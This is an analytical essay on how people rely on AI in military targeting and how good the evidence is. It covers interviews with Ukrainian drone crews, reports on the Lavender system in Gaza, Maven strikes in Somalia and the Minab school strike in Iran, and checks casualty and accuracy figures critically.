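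Fogarty's report on the *Vincennes* shootdown also does not record how many airliners looked threatening or how often a crew nearly fired. It notes that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control in one week of July 1988, and US ships evidently let almost all airliners in the region pass. Most were probably easy cases, so dividing one shootdown by all flights would understate the crews' error rate in hard cases.

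A fair count of errors would also include failures to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS *Stark*, and the Navy then gave captains clearer authority to defend themselves before anyone shot at them. Fogarty listed the *Stark* attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. Recordings like those from the *Vincennes* could help measure both kinds of error if navies also kept recordings from days when nobody fired.

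## Interviews with drone crews in Ukraine

Outsiders studying drone crews in Ukraine have no records comparable to the *Vincennes* data tapes, so they rely mainly on interviews. Few of the interviewees were crew members, and even fewer had used AI much.

Molloy (2024) interviewed 27 Ukrainians and Australians online, including drone operators, manufacturers and academics, for *Drones in Modern Warfare*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre. She finished in June 2024. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* extends her study to mid-2026 with 38 interviews of up to an hour each. The Ukrainians in it were soldiers with front-line experience and people who design or make equipment, while the Australians were officials and specialists. Molloy does not say how she recruited them. She identifies them only by number to protect them, so readers cannot tell which of them flew drones. Many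 of the remarks about AI come from P30, who mentions "my company" and so is probably a manufacturer. P33 seems to belong to a specialised drone unit but says less about AI.

Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) interviewed 12 people in Kyiv in the third quarter of 2024 for *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*. Three flew combat missions: a soldier and a volunteer who flew attack drones, and a volunteer who flew reconnaissance drones. The others included instructors, political advisers, a senior army commander and an entrepreneur. The researchers made their first contacts through the networks of the London School of Economics.

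Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and on conversations with soldiers. It goes into the most detail about AI, but many of its interviewees buy or sell the technology.

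Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS, and built nearly 2 million drones that year. The AI-enhanced drones were only about 0.5% of the total, so a pilot interviewed in 2024 could have flown hundreds of missions without using one.

### What the software does and what people decide

Many of the attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching live video through goggles. Manufacturers sell AI for them as small modules, usually a chip with software and sometimes a camera. Some modules mark possible targets in the video. Others follow an object that the operator has selected and steer the drone towards it, even after the radio link fails. When jamming blocks satellite signals, navigation software can also work out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images.

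Other software helps analysts watching footage from reconnaissance drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Delta system, which displays intelligence on a shared digital map, uses AI to find military equipment in this footage and to rank live feeds by how much is happening in them. People still do most of the classifying and logging.

CSIS reports that a person decides whether to attack and can override the automated functions, including when software coordinates several drones. In a standard mission Molloy describes, the operator sets the search area and orders the attack once the drones have found targets. The drones then work out when and in what order to drop their bombs.

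An override needs a working link, though. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has selected a target, the drone may continue with nobody able to stop it. The operator was in the loop when choosing the target but is no longer on the loop for the rest of the flight. Under the US definitions, the drone could still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But that choice can become wrong within seconds, for example if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

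### Why crews hand over the end of a flight

Molloy says both armies developed AI-guided drones in response to jamming, which can cut off a pilot's video or control shortly before impact. Jamming gives crews a reason to use automatic guidance even if they think they fly better than the software.

Suppose a pilot steering by hand hits the target on 60% of flights when the link holds, and automatic guidance hits it on 45%. With a clear signal, the pilot should keep control. If jamming breaks the link on 70% of flights, and every hand-steered drone that loses its link misses, steering by hand succeeds on only 18% of flights, so the pilot should hand over to the software. The pilot expects the software to hit the target 45% of the time in both cases. With these numbers, handing over makes sense once jamming breaks the link on more than 25% of flights.

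Reliance can therefore rise sharply while trust stays the same, so a log of how often crews use the guidance would be a poor measure of their trust in it. The interviews did not measure trust either, but the spread of fibre-optic drones fits this explanation. These drones trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, so jamming cannot break the link and the pilot can steer until impact. The heavy spool reduces the payload, and the cable can snag on trees. Both armies use the drones despite these drawbacks, and Molloy, citing the Institute for the Study of War among others, reports that Russia is trying to extend the cable's range to as much as 65 km. The armies would have less reason to use cables if they were content to let software finish the flight.

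Handing guidance over to the drone also changes how an attack can fail. A drone that loses its link may crash, while one that guides itself may hit the wrong object. Automatic guidance could therefore increase both hits and mistaken strikes.

### Errors and false detections

P30 told Molloy that a drone locked onto a target could reach it without video or satellite navigation, but only if the target stayed still. Full autonomy became "extremely unreliable" if the crew did not know exactly where the target was or whether it would move. Molloy considers AI guidance for the end of a flight still "immature and unreliable at scale".

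CSIS reports that target-recognition software can recognize decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that AI has difficulty tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets. Both may be true of different models in different conditions. A pilot would need to know which finding applied to their drone in that day's conditions.

None of the operators Molloy quotes describes software marking the wrong object. Such errors may be rare, or pilots may correct them so routinely that they do not think to mention them. Pilots may also never learn of an error because the impact destroyed the camera. The developers evidently expect some errors, since the defence ministry's team measures how often its models produce false positives by testing them on a separate set of images. For a particular tank, these include examples in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

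To save computing power, the ministry reserves some of its automated analysis for the footage that people find hardest, such as small objects filmed from high altitude. The software is probably most useful on this footage, but analysts are also least able to check its output there, and laboratory participants tended to show automation bias in that situation. Ranking the live feeds also creates a risk of omission. If the software ranks a feed of apparently empty fields low, an analyst may never see the camouflaged vehicle in one of them.

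P25, who helped to train Ukrainian soldiers, noticed that they were extremely hesitant to move before drones were in the air. The instructors worried about over-reliance and tried to reinforce basic soldiering skills first. But waiting for reconnaissance may be sensible when enemy drones are watching every road. It becomes over-reliance if soldiers cannot act without drones, or if they treat an empty screen as proof that nobody is there. Being unable to act without drones is a real problem because weather can ground or blind them. In November 2025, fog obscured Pokrovsk for several days, and Russian vehicles attacked in a column that Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed.

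### Friendly forces and danger to the crew

So many units fly drones over the front that crews can struggle to tell friendly drones from enemy ones. P33 told Molloy that coordination with neighbouring units could be "half of your platform's survivability", since those units might otherwise shoot the drone down or jam it. Crews joke that "the only thing worse than enemy EW [electronic warfare] is friendly EW". Coordination is weakest just after a unit moves, before it has made contact with its new neighbours.

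These accounts are mostly about lost drones, so they do not show how often AI-guided drones attack their own side. Fear of friendly forces could make crews rely on automatic guidance more or less. Crews have a reason to use it because it protects a drone from friendly jamming as well as enemy jamming. But a drone without a link cannot receive a late correction, so a crew afraid of hitting its own troops has a reason to keep control.

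Both sides also hunt drone operators and their control stations. Crews place antennas away from people because transmissions can reveal a position. Crews therefore have reason to value software that shortens a mission or lets them work from farther away, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

Some pilots of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, can now work hundreds of kilometres from the front. Researchers could compare their decisions with those of pilots doing the same job near the fighting. This would provide evidence, which no laboratory can produce, about how mortal danger affects decisions. The researchers would have to allow for differences in fatigue, experience and the quality of the connection to the drone.

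### Software that changes before crews can learn it

P33, one of Molloy's participants, said that drone technology changes weekly. Another said that a drone often arrives six months after the army orders it, by which time conditions have changed, so nothing truly works "out of the box". Technical teams in each unit take drones apart and rebuild them. Matlack and colleagues likewise report that developers often identify a problem, solve it and face a new countermeasure within weeks.

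Frequent updates keep the software useful but make it harder for crews to judge how much to rely on it. Suppose a crew uses one version of the guidance on 30 flights and hits the target on 24. The true hit rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%, and the crew may receive a new version before it can narrow that range. Its experience with the old version may then mislead it about the new one.

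How well a drone works also depends on where it is flown. A volunteer reconnaissance pilot told Matlack and colleagues that some sectors of the front were "easy mode" and others "hard mode", and that outdated drones were still useful in the easy ones. A crew that moves from an easy sector to a hard one could find the same software much less reliable.

### Claims about accuracy

Reports about these systems contain many precise-looking numbers, but few of them come with enough information to show how well the software works.

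| Claim | Where it comes from | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS | Rounded ranges in its key findings, without a count of attacks |
| FPV drones hit 30–50% of the time, or as little as 10% with novice pilots, and AI could raise this to about 80% | Max Makarchuk, AI lead at the government's defence technology platform Brave1, cited by Molloy | An official's estimate |
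| AI-assisted targeting raised the hit rate from about 30% early in the war to about 70% by 2024 | An article cited by Molloy | A second-hand report |
| A network of acoustic sensors has a false-positive rate of 1.6% | CSIS | Possibly system records, but the meaning of the rate is unclear |
| AI helps to detect 12,000 enemy targets a week | Ukraine's defence ministry, cited by Molloy | A count of detections, which does not show how many were correct |

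The reported hit rates are fairly similar for drones with AI but not for drones without it. A rise from 30–50% to 80% would make a hit about 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely, while the ranges in CSIS imply an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times. CSIS says "three to four times", which fits only the top of its range for ordinary drones. It also says that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this adds little evidence because its hit rates would imply roughly the same numbers. Molloy's report also adds little because she took the same figures from CSIS.

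The definition of a hit could also affect the comparison. CSIS notes that automated navigation is not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect it to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. If manual attacks must meet a stricter standard, the comparison favours the software. Commanders may also give the new drones to their best crews, or send them to the most heavily jammed sectors. A fair trial would switch the guidance on at random for similar flights in the same sector, and count strikes on the wrong object separately from harmless misses.

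The 1.6% false-positive rate of the acoustic sensors, which listen for drones and missiles, is ambiguous. If it means that 1.6% of alerts are false, crews can believe almost all of them. But if it means that the sensors wrongly flag 1.6% of harmless sounds, most alerts could still be false wherever harmless sources such as cars and birds greatly outnumber drones.

Ukraine has a large store of data on successful attacks. Units submit footage of their strikes, and each verified hit earns them points to spend on drones and other equipment. Failed flights earn no points. Unless the authorities also collect footage of failures, they can count hits but can't calculate a hit rate, and they may never see the attacks in which the software chose badly.

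### Does volume erode human approval?

Large attacks leave little time for each decision. Russia launched 999 drones at Ukraine in one attack on 24 March 2026. Molloy argues that having a person authorise every engagement is becoming unsustainable against threats like this. She recommends that Australia let its defensive systems fire within preset limits unless a person stops them. For some missions, including attacks, she would have a person set the limits before launch and then let the system act on its own. Yet in the same paper she writes that AI-guided drones will always need a human in the loop to prevent targeting errors.

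These recommendations are about future policy and do not show that Ukrainian crews have begun to approve targets without looking at them. Several of Molloy's participants stressed how much people still do. P30 said that strikes without human oversight were not realistic in current conditions, and P29 had not yet seen drones that select and attack their own targets. CSIS reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

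Drone operations also require many people. A single attack on a trench may involve a pilot, a technician, a munitions specialist, a driver and a commander, as well as separate teams flying reconnaissance and relay drones. A drone platoon for one battalion typically has about 30 people. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, all of which people controlled remotely. A year later, a robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for almost six weeks, but it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours.

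Building the drones takes many more people. The soldier who spoke to Matlack and colleagues said his unit needed hundreds of FPV drones a week, and soldering one can take 45 minutes. At that rate, soldering 300 drones would take 225 hours, which is a week's full-time work for more than five people.

This labour does not guarantee careful approval, because most of these people do not check targets. Careful approval depends on how many people do, and how much time each has. If analysts spent 30 seconds on each of the 12,000 weekly detections, they would need 100 hours a week, which three people could manage. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks. Even the larger team could be overwhelmed if most of the detections came on one night. To show that approval had become less careful, researchers would need records of how long people spent on each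 target and how many errors they caught, in both quiet and busy periods.

More junior people now make some of the judgements. P13, who worked with Ukrainian soldiers in training, told Molloy that a Ukrainian corporal who sees a valuable target may attack it immediately without asking permission. A person still decides, but nobody else checks the decision. The corporal is closer to the fighting than headquarters and may understand it better, but may also be more frightened or tired.

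AI also changes which skills the person needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Molloy puts basic operator training at about 30 days and says real competence takes longer, because operators also have to identify targets and coordinate with other units. One of her participants said that even a very intelligent operator may struggle to tell whether a group of infantry is attacking, bringing reinforcements or evacuating casualties, and that operators should ideally have battlefield experience. Automatic guidance does not supply this judgement, so if armies respond to easier flying by shortening all training, they could give more drones to people who are less able to recognise a bad target.

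### Who the interviews miss

Secrecy limits what even willing participants can say. Molloy used only information suitable for public release, so her paper could not include any error rates that the army keeps secret. Matlack and colleagues could not discuss long-range drones in depth with anyone involved, and they withheld their interviewees' names because Russia tries to kill these people. Armies have reasons to hide both failures and successes, so the missing evidence could make these systems look better or worse.

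The people who agreed to talk may also differ from other crews. Recruiting through a university's networks probably favours people with foreign contacts, and interviews with manufacturers favour products still on sale. Crews who died could not be interviewed, and the studies include no Russian crews, who might report different failures.

Even a frank and accurate account may be out of date. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and Molloy repeated this almost word for word in 2026. Her statement is therefore weak evidence about the intervening year, when crews may have replaced their software several times.

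## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The Ukrainian interviews contain few accounts of software choosing the wrong target. Critics have linked AI targeting software to many civilian deaths in Gaza, Somalia and Iran, but neither Israel nor the United States has released records of what its operators saw on their screens or how long they looked. Outsiders must rely on anonymous testimony from Israeli officers, casualty counts from Somalia, and leaks from a Pentagon investigation into the bombing of an Iranian school.

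### Mistakes that troops make without AI

Soldiers also attack the wrong people when no software advises them. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight. A helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because the crew thought it was preventing an attack.

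A person made the final decision in all of these cases, so human approval does not guarantee that a target is legitimate. CNA's figure of one half is the share of civilian deaths that resulted from misidentification, not the rate at which troops misidentify people. If troops decide 10,000 times whether someone is hostile and wrongly kill 20 civilians, they are wrong 0.2% of the time, even if those 20 deaths are half of all the civilian deaths they cause. CNA's figure is therefore not directly comparable with a targeting system's error rate.

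CNA also reports that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. This figure is a less suitable baseline for unaided judgement because CNA's examples of friendly fire include the Navy jet that a Patriot battery shot down.

From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved some checks earlier, before anyone had to decide whether to fire. For example, planners used surveillance to establish what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. CNA found that these changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to missions. AI could help with this early work or speed up the later decisions about whether to fire, and the two uses might affect civilians very differently.

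### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates how likely people are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer recalled handling dozens of Lavender's recommendations a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the magazine, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

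The magazine also reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong and that the army considered this tolerable. Checking the target's sex would catch some of these errors, because the armed groups' fighters are men, but it could not show that a man was a civilian. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and two of those ten people are women, a perfect check of sex would still miss eight errors.

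The number of recommendations does not fully explain why the checks were so short. Checking 60 recommendations at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so an officer with no other work could have spent far longer on each one. The officer may have had other duties, had nothing more to examine, or seen no point in looking longer.

#### What the Israeli military says

According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, the Israeli military describes its systems as tools for managing intelligence that show correlations in data, and denies that they create targets.

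Part of this dispute is about terminology. If software ranks people by their apparent links to Hamas and an officer chooses from the top of the list, the software is an AI decision-support system whether or not anyone calls its output a target. Sylvia makes a similar point and adds that analysts would need to know how reliable the correlations were.

Sylvia also thinks that the large number of targets Israel has struck makes it less likely that people analysed each one thoroughly. This is weak evidence without a count of the analysts. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify the reports without full access to the military's systems.

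#### Decisions made before the recommendation arrived

Even if the account of the 20-second checks is accurate, the limits set on civilian deaths may explain more of the civilian toll than the officer who made those checks. According to the reports that Sylvia discusses, commanders worked with preset limits on how many civilians a strike could kill, allegedly 15 to 20 for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior militant commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike.

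Better identification would prevent only some of the deaths, because the reported limits allowed strikes to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant. Even if Lavender and its reviewers identified 100 junior militants without a mistake, strikes on all of them could kill 1,500 to 2,000 civilians and stay within those limits.

Commanders can also decide how confident the software must be before it recommends someone. One of +972's sources said the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because it depended on where officers set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of threshold could matter.

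| | Strict cutoff | Looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| People recommended | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Civilians among them | 50 | 800 |
| Civilians approved by a reviewer who accepts everything | 50 | 800 |
| Civilians approved by a reviewer who catches half the errors | 25 | 400 |

A careful reviewer with the looser cutoff approves eight times as many civilians for targeting as a careless one with the strict cutoff. An investigator who looked only at the reviewers' behaviour would miss most of this difference.

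A lack of feedback could make the problem worse. According to the +972 report, the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Sylvia saw no sign that the military was trying to learn from its strikes, although he thought it could verify many deaths fairly easily. If nobody tells reviewers which approvals were mistakes, they cannot learn when to distrust the software, however much experience they gain.

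### Why the testimony and the experiments might disagree

In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli military personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes recommended by AI than strikes recommended by human officers. By contrast, the officers who spoke to +972 described near-automatic approval of Lavender's recommendations.

- Quotas and orders. Sylvia lists pressure to approve large numbers of targets, which was absent from the experiments, among the likely causes of hasty reviews. If orders were the main cause, officers should also have hurried through recommendations from human analysts, and should have slowed down when commanders asked for fewer targets.
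- Repetition. An officer who approves dozens of recommendations a day for weeks may stop looking closely at them, especially when tired. In that case, review times should have become shorter over a shift and over the first weeks of the war.
- Anger. The war began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and participants in the experiments who felt more vengeful also approved more strikes.
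- Interface. The experiments used a replica, and the real screens may have presented less information or made approval easier. In the experiments, participants became less averse to AI when they saw more information, so a sparse display would have to speed up approval in some other way, such as by leaving nothing to examine.
- Biased testimony. Officers who contact journalists may have seen the worst practices, or may prefer to blame a machine for decisions they regret.

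The experiments also compared AI recommendations with human ones, whereas the testimony gives the time officers spent on Lavender's recommendations but does not include a figure for an analyst's. If officers spent 20 seconds on a recommendation from Lavender and 15 on one from a colleague, they would have been slightly more cautious with the machine, but they would still have been hasty with both.

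Orders probably explain a good part of the difference, because they applied to many officers at once and the reports about civilian-death limits describe them directly. But the orders, the anger and the heavy workload all began in the same few days, so we can't separate their effects using testimony from that period. Logs of how long officers spent on human and AI recommendations, before and after commanders changed the rules, would be much more useful for this.

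### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven began as a Pentagon project to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. It reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. It published the analysis in November 2026 with The Intercept, where it appeared as Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

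Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first, second and fourth rows below. The figures in the other rows are derived from these.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |
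| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times as large a share |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

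The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could easily be chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time. The strikes that harmed civilians were also no deadlier than before, averaging about 2.8 deaths each in the first period and 2.5 in the second.

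#### More strikes as a cause or a rival explanation

Maven may have caused harm by increasing the number of strikes, so the growth in strikes doesn't rule it out as a cause. The project aimed to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If it succeeded, some of the 89 additional strikes, and the deaths they caused, happened because of the software. Deaths per strike is the right measure of whether Maven made individual attacks more dangerous, but it hides this effect. Total deaths matter more for judging whether Maven's arrival left Somalis less safe.

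But the United States also changed its rules. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also made more use of private contractors.

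These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one without AI. Some of the strikes in Airwars' "before" period also took place under the looser rules, so comparing strikes before and after December 2017 does not isolate the effect of either the rules or Maven. Monthly figures would help, because if strikes had already increased sharply between the rule change and Maven's arrival, the rules would be the more likely cause of that increase.

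A drone pilot and strike analyst quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* said that in Afghanistan his teams normally had to satisfy five conditions before a strike, such as confirming that no civilians were present. In Africa, they had to satisfy fewer, and he recalled "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He served in Somalia after Maven arrived, but he blames people's attitude and the missing safeguards, not the software. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, similarly told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Commanders may have chosen Somalia for early trials of Maven partly because oversight was weak there. If so, weak oversight could explain both the trials and the deaths.

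According to Bot Mutiny, the article concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they do not show that AI increased harm either. The US military rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If Maven contributed to only ten of the 153 strikes, it could not have caused most of the change. Palantir, which supplies the current Maven software, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

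#### Disagreement about the number of deaths

The result also depends on which deaths the analysis counts. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions killed 91 to 167 civilians, based on cases that the US military confirmed or at least two credible sources reported. The US military had confirmed five deaths. If Airwars is right, the official record omits about 95% of the deaths, and an analysis of that record could not detect a threefold rise.

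Airwars' minimum of 91 is lower than the 104 deaths it counted for the four years around Maven's arrival, so the organisation has either added cases since or applied a different standard. This does not undermine the comparison as long as it applied the same standard before and after December 2017. But journalists and relatives may have become more likely to report deaths as strikes became more frequent, which would make the recorded rise larger than the real one.

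### A vehicle that people had missed

A 2019 attack in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

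The survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. The soldiers would probably not have noticed the vehicle without Maven, but they might have had time to find out who was inside if there had been no raid. Software that finds more objects protects soldiers from threats they would otherwise miss, but it also means they have to judge more people and may misjudge some of them.

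Maven's early models often misidentified objects too. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's account of Manson's book, says they correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Air Force Times reports later Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. If analysts and Maven make errors independently, the analyst is right in about 78% of the cases where only one of them is. An analyst who usually overruled that version of Maven would therefore have been acting sensibly, though an experimenter who counted only rejections might call it algorithm aversion.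 The software that US forces used in Iran was newer and may have been better.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Foreign Policy in Focus's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 US strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

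A single person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. Over the whole first month, the average would be about 3 minutes 20 seconds. But the Pentagon could have divided the work among more than one person.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target with one check | Time per target with two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
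| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

With 20 people on duty at all times, as many as in the US Army exercises with Maven, each target could receive almost half an hour of review. This would take 40 reviewers working in two 12-hour shifts. Without knowing how many people reviewed targets and what other work they had, nobody can infer from the number of strikes that each review was short.

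Planners also prepare many targets before a war starts. Sylvia distinguishes targets that analysts identify in advance and store in a "bank" from dynamic targets, which forces find and attack in real time. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets came from a bank and analysts had spent an hour on each during the previous year. The officers on duty might reasonably spend most of their time on the other 100. One reviewer working only on those for 24 hours would have about 14 minutes for each.

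The value of advance preparation depends on how well it is kept up to date. A minute spent looking at a photograph from last week could be more useful than an hour of careful work done in 2015. Reviewers can also spend a long time on questions that do not protect civilians, such as which bomb to use.

Some critics think that human review has fallen behind. In the foreword to McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard's *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, Jan Egeland warns that AI can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review intelligence. Both could well be right, but as in Ukraine, testing their claims would require records of review times and of the errors that reviewers caught. An army could respond to faster software by hiring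 more reviewers, or by attacking only the targets that people have had time to check.

The quality of the targets may fall as a campaign continues. O'Connor cites a report that the US commander in the region had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Israel apparently moved towards dynamic strikes in Gaza as it used up its prepared targets. If a smaller share of the remaining candidates are real military targets, reviewers should become stricter at the same time as commanders are finding it harder to fill the list.

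### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports 123 children killed, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) reports 123 deaths.

The school had once been part of a military site. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was fenced off from the neighbouring base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Yet the building was still labelled as military in the data that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, passed to US Central Command.

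Later reports described failures at other points. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays US press reports that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to these reports, some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets.

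The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, first given to CNN by three sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored the alerts for "expediency".

| Reported failure | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|
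| Analysts recorded the school in a system with no link to the main database | Connecting the two systems |
| The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military | Removing old targets from the list until someone checks them again |
| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | Blocking approval until someone answers the alert |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated information | Telling them what Maven does not check, or adding the check |

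The last two failures are almost opposites. People who ignored an alert relied too little on the software's warning, while people who assumed Maven would warn them, and took the lack of a warning as reassurance, made an error of omission. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while Central Command staff were using another, or if different people made each mistake. Telling everyone to trust the software less would address only the second problem and could make the first one worse.

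It would also help to know how many of the 1,000 targets had an alert about old intelligence. If only ten did, ignoring one was reckless. If 700 did, officials may have learned to dismiss them all. Ignoring an alert would still have been dangerous, but the remedy would have to include fewer and better alerts, or many more people to handle them.

More review time might not have saved the children. A reviewer who spent half an hour with the Defense Intelligence Agency's label and no recent image would probably have approved the target, while one who spent two minutes looking at a recent satellite photograph might have noticed the sports field.

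#### Was the software at fault?

According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. 凤凰网 reports that the company also says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Palantir's position is compatible with the claim that staff relied on Maven too much, because the software may have worked as designed while its users expected it to perform a check it was never meant to perform.

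Palantir's responsibility still depends on what the company and the Pentagon told those users. If training materials stated clearly that Maven does not check the age of intelligence, most of the responsibility lies with the staff and their commanders, but if the display made old and new information look equally reliable, its designers share the blame. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don’t get them".

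The error could have happened without AI. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said that US forces commonly relied on outdated imagery, although a targeter should treat the first image only as a starting point. Misidentification also caused many of the civilian casualties that CNA studied in Afghanistan. Faster targeting could still have made this kind of mistake more likely to kill people, because a force that strikes 1,000 sites on the first day, rather than 50, can leave fewer of its doubtful ones for later.

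#### What the Pentagon has released

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March and included interviews with service members who took part. According to the Associated Press (2026), more than 120 days after the strike the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

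In September, officials described some of the investigators' conclusions to the press, including the over-reliance on AI. By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings. The public accounts therefore come from officials who chose what to disclose, and some may have wanted to protect their own agency by blaming another agency, a contractor or a machine. The investigators could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the target's history: when each system last updated its entry for the school, which alerts appeared, who saw them, and how long each person spent on the decision.

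## Emergency call centres and hospitals

Emergency call centres and hospitals can study how people respond to a machine's advice much more openly than armed forces do. They can randomly choose the cases in which staff see the advice, find out later what was wrong with each patient, and publish the results. Their staff work under time pressure and can make fatal mistakes, but they are rarely in danger and nobody is trying to deceive their software.

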